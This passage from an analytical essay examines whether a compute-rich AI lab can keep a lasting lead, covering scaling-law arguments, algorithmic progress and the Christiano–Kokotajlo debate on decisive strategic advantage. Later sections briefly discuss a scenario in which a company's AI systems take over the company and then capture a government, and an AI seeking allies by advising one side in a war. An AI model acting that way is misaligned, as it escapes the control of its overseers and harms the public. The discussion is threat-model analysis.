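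Their recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring clearer records of which models a product contains. They also want an American effort to build competitive open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), one aim of the inquiry was to find out whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. An American alternative still needs to improve. In Raschka's December comparison, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models, nearly twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

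## Whether a larger budget keeps buying a lead

Developers with less money match a frontier model within months, but by then the leading labs have spent more and built better models. The size of their lead depends on how much the extra compute improves a model. If the returns to compute shrink fast enough, a lab with a thousand times its rivals' compute will end up with a model only slightly better than theirs. If they don't, the richest lab can stay well ahead for as long as it can pay for more compute.

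### How prediction error falls with compute

In the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers call its average error the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent, and 1.6 if it was 20 per cent.

Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. Formulas that describe this are called scaling laws, and a common one is

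L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L0,

where C is the number of operations in the training run. L0 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and α sets how quickly it falls. If α is 0.155, ten times the compute removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

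Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before. With A at 1070, going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP lowers it by about 0.26, while going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers it by 0.03. The second step costs an extra $1.7 billion at $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used this formula to argue that developers with very little money will nearly catch up with the richest. They imagined two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The small developer goes on spending $1,000, while the leader spends more every year. They set A at 1070, α at 0.155 and L0 at 1.7, and assumed three rates of growth:

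- Hardware does 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, for both developers.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much each year, for both developers.
- The leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year.

Effective compute counts all of these improvements together. The small developer's grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the leader's grows 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their losses is

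1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)].

| Years | Leader's spending on a run | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The leader's reducible loss falls by 34 per cent a year and the small developer's by 19 per cent, so at first the leader pulls away. After 3.3 years, the leader's reducible loss is about 0.22 and the small developer's is 0.42. From then on the gap narrows, because 19 per cent of 0.42 is more than 34 per cent of 0.22. After ten years the leader is paying 340,000 times as much for an advantage of 0.09. After fifteen it would have to spend about $200 billion on a single run to be 0.03 ahead.

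When the gap peaks depends on the inputs. With an older estimate of 0.057 for α, it peaks after nine or ten years. The count starts in the year when the small developer's budget was enough for a leading model, which for $1,000 was about 2017.

If this is the right way to measure an advantage, a lab with a great deal of compute can't keep a large lead by spending alone. But by the same numbers, the leader's advantage measured in time keeps growing. The small developer needs 1.93 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one, so at the ten-year mark it is more than nine years from reaching the leader's current loss.

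So it matters how much difference a gap of 0.09 makes. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts better. The result is about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years. They take this increase as a sign that the models are becoming hard to tell apart. A real reader would need much more text, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so the models still seem to me far from equal.

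The argument is stronger for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate that a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. That corresponds to about 81 times the training compute, so these users catch up much faster than someone training a model from scratch. Their data on commercial models fit this, since the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best overall. When they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they called the data inconclusive. People who only run models still depend on someone making them available.

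### Reinforcement learning and competition

The loss formula describes a model learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning and on text that other models produce, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concede. These methods can teach skills that human text does not contain, and the three researchers are unsure whether their conclusion holds for such training.

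The formula can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same loss after the main phase of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A lab with more chips can also do more reinforcement learning. The returns to that may diminish too, but the scaling law for text doesn't establish how quickly.

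Even for ordinary text, two models with nearly the same average loss can differ greatly in ability. Elementary arithmetic makes up a tiny part of what people write, so learning to add lowers a model's average loss very little, even though it makes the model much more useful.

Competition can also magnify small differences. A runner who is 1 per cent faster may win nearly every race, and an AI system can look for situations that its opponent handles badly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that in such contests a developer with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away, at least until both sides approach perfect play. A lab with a lot of compute therefore has more reason to keep spending if it wants to outmanoeuvre a rival than if it wants its models to write slightly better summaries.

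### Measures with and without a ceiling

Three of the five authors of *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also wrote the meek-models paper. In the later work, they ask which ways of measuring performance make the small developer catch up. They write performance as a function P(C) of effective compute, and assume that it changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. Both developers start from C0, the small one's compute grows a-fold a year and the leader's grows b-fold, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. They call a measure "meek" if

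P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t grows,

whatever the values of a, b and C0. They call any other measure "mighty". They prove two results:

- A measure with an upper limit is always meek. Both developers approach the same limit, and the one that gets there first has nowhere further to go.
- A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C falls to zero. This result also requires the measure's growth to be reasonably regular.

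The double logarithm marks the boundary because it turns exponential growth into a constant difference. Taking the logarithm of b^t gives t × log b, and taking it again gives log t + log log b. Subtracting the small developer's value from the leader's cancels the log t. With growth rates of 14 and 3.92, the gap settles at about 0.66. But log log C grows extremely slowly. A millionfold increase in compute, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises it only from 3.8 to 4.1. Most of the unbounded measures people use grow faster than that, so the leader's advantage on them keeps growing as long as its compute grows faster than the small developer's.

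Closely related measures can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose the small developer's model makes one mistake in 1,000 steps and the leader's makes one in 10,000.

| Measure | Small developer | Leader | Gap |
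|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task completed half the time | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

If both developers now cut their error rates tenfold, the gap in success shrinks to 0.09 points, while the gap in task length grows to more than 62,000 steps. The models are the same in both rows. Someone who needs a short job done reliably will soon find them equally good, but someone who wants to hand over a year of work will increasingly prefer the leader's.

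One real measure of this second kind is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Fogelson and colleagues extended METR's trend for the leader and assumed that a small developer with a fixed budget would follow the same path at 55 per cent of the speed, starting level with GPT-4. Under these assumptions, the leader would have a horizon of about 320 hours at the start of 2030, and the small developer would have one of 8 hours. On a one-hour task, the leader's model would succeed 13 percentage points more often. By 2035 that difference would be only 1 point, but the horizons would be about 120,000 hours for the leader and 220 hours for the small developer. Fogelson and colleagues call the projection stylised, and it would be unwise to take the 2035 horizons literally.

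In a common way of rating chess players, a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y), ignoring draws. If the best human has a strength of 1, a phone's chess program 99 and a data centre's 9,999, the phone beats the human 99 per cent of the time and the data centre does so 99.99 per cent of the time. Nobody needs the data centre to beat a human, but when the two programs play each other, the data centre wins about 99 games out of 100.

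The worked example with loss also supports both readings. After ten years, the difference in loss has shrunk to 0.09, but the small developer's reducible loss is seven times the leader's, up from about twice at the peak. Fogelson and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its reducible loss once errors are rare. The small developer's model would then fail about seven times as often. That hardly matters if both models nearly always succeed, unless each failure costs something like a million dollars.

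Whether a compute-rich lab keeps its lead therefore depends on what its customers or its government want from it. It keeps an advantage in work where completing longer tasks or playing better is always worth more, and loses it in work where performance above a certain level has little extra value. Some dangerous abilities are of the second kind. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, a better model may add little harm, so the ability could spread even if only the leaders have it at first. The number of targets a hacker can attack at once, however, has no such limit. So export controls could maintain a lasting gap in some abilities but only delay a rival in others.

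Even on a measure with a ceiling, the gap usually widens before it narrows, and the narrowing may take many years, long enough for a leader to use its advantage. But the leader's advantage lasts only while its spending grows faster than everyone else's, which requires revenue. If customers stop paying enough for better models, the gap in compute may shrink. The framework also leaves out rewards that depend on rank. If a government gives its whole contract to the best model, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one.

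### Whether small developers get the same improvements

The small developer catches up only because better hardware and algorithms help everyone. The figure of 2.8-fold a year for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed hundreds of published models. New algorithms would be more valuable at larger scales if they had changed the exponents in the scaling law, but the paper judged this effect negligible.

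*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how the benefit of a new design could depend on the size of the run. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Everyone could read about the design, but only developers with large budgets would gain much from it.

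Experiments suggest that this has happened on a large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with up to 29 million weights, with and without important inventions. Most changes made since 2017 each less than doubled efficiency, and their gains were about the same at every size tested. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with size. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one.

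They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. In very small runs, all the improvements since 2012, including rough estimates for data, give less than a 100-fold gain.

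The larger figure relies on a long extrapolation from tiny models, and it would change considerably if LSTMs scaled slightly better than they did in the experiments. It is also smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for the same period. But the experiments avoid a weakness in the historical data, where newer models were nearly always larger too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of scale.

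The choice of comparison also matters for the future. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. As these models grow, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no progress over time. Much of the 2.8-fold annual gain may therefore come from running the transformer, invented in 2017, at ever larger scales. A developer who already uses transformers and never increases its budget would get little of that part of the gain.

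Small developers benefit a good deal from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly available training recipes and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they amount to a gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. They also think that improvements in model design mattered mainly because they stopped very large runs from failing, which helps developers who can afford such runs.

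In the worked example, if the small developer's algorithms and data improve 1.9-fold a year while the leader's improve 2.8-fold, the gap in loss peaks at 0.30 after nearly four years instead of 0.20 after 3.3. After ten years it is still 0.17, about twice the ten-year gap in the original example. The calculation mixes rates from different kinds of study, so only the direction and rough size of the change are informative. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this sort of progress has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget. The small developer still eventually catches up on measures with a ceiling, but takes longer.

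A compute-rich lab thus gets more than a small one from ideas available to both. It may also learn sooner which ideas are good, because an invention that greatly improves a large training run can look unimpressive in a small one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which new algorithms do nothing for a developer until it has enough compute to use them. Even a compute-rich lab may need more chips before it can benefit from a very good idea.

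### The acceleration of 2026

Scaling laws predict that loss falls more and more slowly when compute grows at a steady rate. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 that seemed to show the opposite. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). They are all below the meek-models formula's floor of 1.7 because OpenAI tested the models on its own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

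In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

This doesn't mean that the scaling law has failed. How much more effective compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would need depends on L0 for OpenAI's code, which outsiders don't know. If α were again 0.155, the fall would need only about three times as much with an L0 of zero, but 19 times as much with an L0 of 0.5. At the growth rates in the meek-models paper, a leader gains a factor of 19 in little more than a year.

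The slow years before 2026 are harder to explain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A leader on the meek-models trend would have increased its effective compute more than a thousandfold in that time. OpenAI apparently made no such increase in the main phase of training, and got most of its progress from reinforcement learning and other later stages.

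A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that fits both periods. OpenAI failed to scale up the main phase of training for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips it already had to train a series of larger models. If so, the acceleration was catching up, and the average since 2022, roughly 0.06 a year, would be a better guide to the future than 0.156. AI may instead have begun to speed up OpenAI's research. The steep line covers less than a year, which is too short to decide between the two explanations.

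Some of the apparent change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve is an artefact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls this possible but unlikely.

Capabilities have not improved on the same schedule as loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse pattern in 2026, with a break in loss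 but no matching break in Epoch's general index. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output when they reason at length.

The meek-models argument depends on the leader's loss flattening out as it approaches the floor. OpenAI's figures suggest that in 2026 a lab with a large fleet was still far enough from the floor to make rapid gains. If gw is right, those gains came from combining research with chips that OpenAI already had, so a rival with a comparable fleet could have repeated them, but a small developer that learned the same methods could not. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a loss curve for Anthropic that also falls over time. However, labs use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so comparing the two curves can't show which company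 is ahead.

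## When a lead becomes decisive and when it fades

A lab can be ahead of every rival without being able to dominate them. A lead of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly, but it is also harder to keep if most of the improvement comes from outside the lab.

### Lead time and takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single project could dictate the future. His answer depends on how far ahead the leading project is and how long the "takeoff" lasts, meaning the rise from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. According to Katja Grace's summary of the argument, the leaders of some past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the leader in AI is six months ahead and takeoff takes two weeks, the leader completes it more than five months before the runner-up begins its own. With the same lead and a ten-year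 takeoff, the runner-up begins when the leader is a twentieth of the way through, and other companies and governments have years to respond.

Even when the two takeoffs overlap, a short lead can be decisive if progress accelerates. Suppose the leader's capability doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and a rival follows the same path three months behind. For the first year, the rival is less than one doubling behind. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, after about 23 months, the rival has not finished its third, although it is still three months behind.

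The length of the lead depends partly on how much developers share. In slides, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and level with the others if they shared everything. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he added that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. He thought a single company was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute.

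A simple model in the same paper implies that secrecy also favours large groups. Suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any given idea within a year. A team of ten, working at the same rate per person, has a 63 per cent chance, 6.6 times as high. If others have published all but one of the ideas needed, the team is 6.6 times as likely as the lone researcher to build the AI that year. If nobody publishes and the AI needs five ideas, the team is 6.6^5, or about 13,000, times as likely to succeed. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

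He also explains why a careful developer might want a long lead. If making a system safe took six months of extra work, a developer only three months ahead could not do that work without losing first place.

### Progress spread over many projects

In an alternative view written for Grace's reading group in 2014, Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, through a country or an alliance. A small group with better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group also has a reason to sell or lease its technology, which earns more when more people use it. War weakens that reason because customers may be enemies, but Christiano expects alliances to then share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Grace added that most of a project's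 improvement comes from the rest of the world until the project's own AI does most of the work of improving it, so until then the rest of the world must be improving at a similar speed.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already have transformed the economy and armies by the time the first extremely capable system appeared, and that system would face strong competitors from the start. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double.

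AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this view some support. It measures a sudden jump in a technology by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to produce one, though it considers the question open.

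Christiano describes a fast takeoff as economic growth rising from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between. Yudkowsky objects that he actually expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case economic statistics would give no warning.

Christiano did describe one way a small organisation could leap ahead. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources at the old prices might hold 90 per cent at the new ones. He thought this unlikely because it would have to take almost everyone by surprise. Technology companies now spend so heavily on AI that such a surprise is less likely than when he wrote.

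### Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to show that one project could dominate even if Christiano was right about takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he started from Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument has four steps:

1. At several moments in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.
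2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 years (30 ÷ 10) or 0.3 years (30 ÷ 100) should be worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret and uses everyone else's can build such a lead without doing more research than the rest of the world.
4. Leaks, spying and pressure to make money will not become 10 to 100 times stronger, so the project can keep its secrets for the few years it needs.

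He concluded that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

For the historical step, Kokotajlo borrowed chess Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points stronger wins about 90 per cent of games. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. Navies changed just as fast, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in the Europe of 1910, and that the United States had a technological lead of about this size in Afghanistan but was still defeated politically. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered Western Europe before its economy collapsed, but he accepted the point about Afghanistan. *AGI is not a milestone* makes a similar objection to arguments about AI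 in general. It says the people who make them often confuse what a system can do with the power it has, which depends on the institutions around it.

The third step in the argument is that a project could become dominant without doing more research than all the others combined. If 100 projects each find ten ideas a year, and 99 publish everything while the leader publishes nothing, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and each of the others gains 990. The leader therefore gets further ahead every year while doing 1 per cent of the research.

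On secrecy, Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. He also pointed to DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, as evidence that a lab could survive for years without selling much.

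He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the takeoff. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, the low end of which is far short of the 30 years in his first step.

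### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In January 2021 he withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) explains that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in clock time. After three years, the secretive project among the hundred is 30 ideas ahead. But the others gain 990 ideas a year, so they reach its present position in 11 days. If all hundred projects then work ten times as fast, the same 30-idea lead amounts to about one day.

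He revised his model so that projects with more ideas find new ones faster. Suppose the leader starts with 200 ideas and its rival with 100, and the leader's stock doubles every year. If both keep everything secret and progress in the same way, the rival's stock also doubles every year.

Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which the rival can also use. The leader finds the other 10 per cent itself and keeps them secret. The rival also does secret research, and finds new ideas at the same rate relative to what it already knows. In the first year, both gain 180 public ideas, and the leader finds 20 of its own while the rival finds 10.

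| Year | Leader's ideas | Rival's ideas, all secret | Rival's clock-time delay | Rival's ideas, 90% public | Rival's clock-time delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 12 months | 290 | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 12 months | 679 | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 12 months | 1,467 | 1.0 month |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 12 months | 6,239 | 9 days |

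With full secrecy, the gap in ideas grows from 100 to 3,200, but the rival stays exactly a year behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time between them stays the same. With mostly public research, the gap in ideas grows only from 100 to 161, and the delay falls from six months to nine days. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally. These delays assume that each year's ideas arrive evenly.

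The 2019 argument therefore holds if everyone keeps secrets, because the leader stays a year ahead while faster progress reduces the lead it needs. When most ideas are public, faster progress reduces both the leader's actual lead and the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He told one commenter that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

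Another commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the number of secret ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In the table, though, the leader's advantage falls from half of what it knows to 2.5 per cent. An extra 161 ideas seem unlikely to decide a conflict between sides that each know more than 6,000, unless one of the 161 is an overwhelming weapon.

He also thought a lead could grow. Besides keeping its ideas to itself, a leading company can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, attract the best researchers and investors, and learn from the data of a growing number of users. These advantages would have to be very strong to offset shared progress.

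### Is 30 per cent of the research enough?

After withdrawing the argument, Kokotajlo still guessed that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive strategic advantage. The guess doesn't follow from his model. If the leader finds 30 per cent of its new ideas itself, the other 70 per cent are public, and the rival's secret research is just as productive relative to what it knows, then over three years the rival's delay still falls from seven months to less than two.

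The leader does better against a rival that does no secret research. That rival's delay levels off at about five months, and the leader then knows about 43 per cent more. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on wars and weapons, which the model leaves out.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the largest user among the labs, had between a tenth and a seventh of the world's running AI compute. Its share of AI research may have been larger, because much of that compute is not used for research. OpenAI had 28 per cent of the compute that the five leading labs used. If those labs did all the relevant research, in proportion to their chips, OpenAI's share of it would already have been close to Kokotajlo's figure of 30 per cent.

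But research output doesn't rise in proportion to chips. Doubling a lab's compute may double its experiments without doubling its discoveries, because some experiments repeat others and some research has to happen in sequence. Results also depend on talented researchers and good data, which a chip count doesn't measure. Other labs, universities and smaller companies do some of the relevant work, which lowers OpenAI's share. Its share of the research could be well above or below 28 per cent.

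### Would the project with the most chips pull ahead?

Christiano made a different objection in the discussion of the 2019 essay. He thought a project that hoarded its technology would fall behind for lack of money and equipment. Companies constantly pay to use each other's private inventions, and a project that sells its own can use the income to buy more chips and more of other people's technology. He also doubted that rare, gifted people talking to each other drive most AI progress, and gave more weight to compute, energy, data and other software.

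Kokotajlo asked whether this made dominance less likely, since if compute drives progress, the project with the most compute might pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano replied that a project with more compute than all the others together would account for a large part of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo had meant a project with more compute than any single rival. Christiano said that in that case, a small part of the world's compute would be enough to win simply because one project held it. Computing power would then be worth far more combined than divided, and investors would have every reason to combine it. If they had not, that would be a gigantic market failure, which he thought was possible but would need explaining.

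Today's prices weaken the first half of that reply. The largest technology companies' capital spending is nearly 1 per cent of world output, so a buyer could outspend all of them together with about another 1 per cent. That would be around twenty times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, but only a small part of world spending. Christiano could answer that if compute were about to decide who rules the world, rival buyers would bid up its price until it took up a large part of world spending. Rising rental prices suggest that some of this bidding is under way.

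Another possible reason markets have not pooled all the chips is that huge organisations are hard to run. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which limits how large a company can usefully become. Copies of one AI that all served the same person would largely remove that limit. If so, the lack of a single pool today is only weak evidence that none will form. If investors pooled the world's chips because the chips were worth more together, they would create the dominant project that Christiano thought unlikely.

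Compute might matter less than either of them assumed. If better software alone can keep speeding up AI progress, which Forethought considers plausible, a lab might pull ahead without buying more compute than its rivals.

Kokotajlo did come to accept much of the point about money. In an economy growing that fast, an investor rich enough to fund a secret project one year might be poor compared with its competitors' backers a few years later. Another participant suggested that a lab could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The frontier labs now do this, though their rivals gain some of their models' abilities through distillation.

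### States, companies and coalitions

Christiano had no trouble imagining a major country pulling ahead in technology and then winning a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up. His doubts were about companies, and the distribution of chips partly supports this distinction. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022, while OpenAI had only about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. A state can also avoid the funding problem by taxing the whole economy, including the companies that sell AI, to pay for a project that keeps its discoveries secret.

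Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, usually after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. Such a company would not need to outgrow the state first, because it would acquire the state's army, its taxes and its power to seize other people's chips.

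Grace thought Kokotajlo had skipped most of the difficulty. A project spending a billion dollars a year accounted for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. The 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's examples belonged to great powers, which needed only a few doublings. By the same rough measure, OpenAI, with revenue of over $40 billion a year, would still need about 11.

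Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did something similar in Peru. Some members of Grace's reading group attributed the Spanish conquests to European diseases and the many local people who joined the invaders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would look for allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between people. The conquests show that wealth is a poor guide to who wins, but they are weaker evidence about how often small groups succeed, since the many that failed are less famous.

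The companies behind the leader could also join forces. The other four leading labs together had about two and a half times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would work, because the leader could keep using whatever its rivals published or leaked. To prevent this, they would have to keep secrets across many organisations, which would put a few people in charge of the whole coalition. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength, and pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could unite against the most powerful one but usually don't. Christiano expected any coalition to look much like the existing world economy, held together by trade. He also asked why the leader should be able to spy on everyone else when they couldn't spy on it. Kokotajlo answered that a large part of the world contains many more people who might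 leak or sell a secret than one company does.

This reply is more convincing for ideas than for hardware. Chip owners and manufacturers could restrain a leader by refusing to supply it, without having to keep secrets from it, although antitrust law might forbid them to refuse together.

Kokotajlo has since co-written *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the plan would have the United States and China be extremely open with each other about their AI research to prevent a race. In Kokotajlo's model, sharing that research would also shorten the front-runner's lead.

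### What the compute evidence can test

Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If Kokotajlo's conversion from historical to modern leads is right, a lead of that length would equal 30 years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 50 to 90 times as fast as it was then. The leader's closest rivals with closed models are usually less far behind, so progress would have to be even faster for its lead over them to be decisive.

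The evidence can also test whether followers speed up along with the leader. The model assumes that public ideas reach everyone at once, but in practice a follower has to notice an idea, get it to work and train an AI system with it. If this takes four months no matter how fast the frontier moves, the leader stays at least four months ahead, and its lead becomes more valuable as progress accelerates. A commenter on the retraction similarly argued that secrets would be easier to keep if spying sped up less than research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

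The measured delays show no clear trend, which slightly supports the idea of a fixed delay, although the gap in hacking ability did narrow. Compute affects the outcome because a developer with the leader's methods but a fifth of its chips needs five times as long for the same training run.

Chip use could show whether a leading lab had started to become more secretive. A lab that turned away most of its customers but kept its chips running would be behaving as Kokotajlo predicted in 2019. But counting chips can't establish whether a lead equivalent to 30 years would be enough to conquer the world, or whether a company could capture a government.

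## How automated research and reinvestment could widen a gap

If the leader's progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same few months behind falls further behind in ability. Two feedback loops could speed up that progress. In the research loop, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. In the revenue loop, customers pay to use AI, and the developer spends the money on chips that let it train better models and serve more customers. Either loop could turn an unequal start into a lasting gap, but only if it runs faster for the leader than for everyone else.

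### How much of the research AI already does

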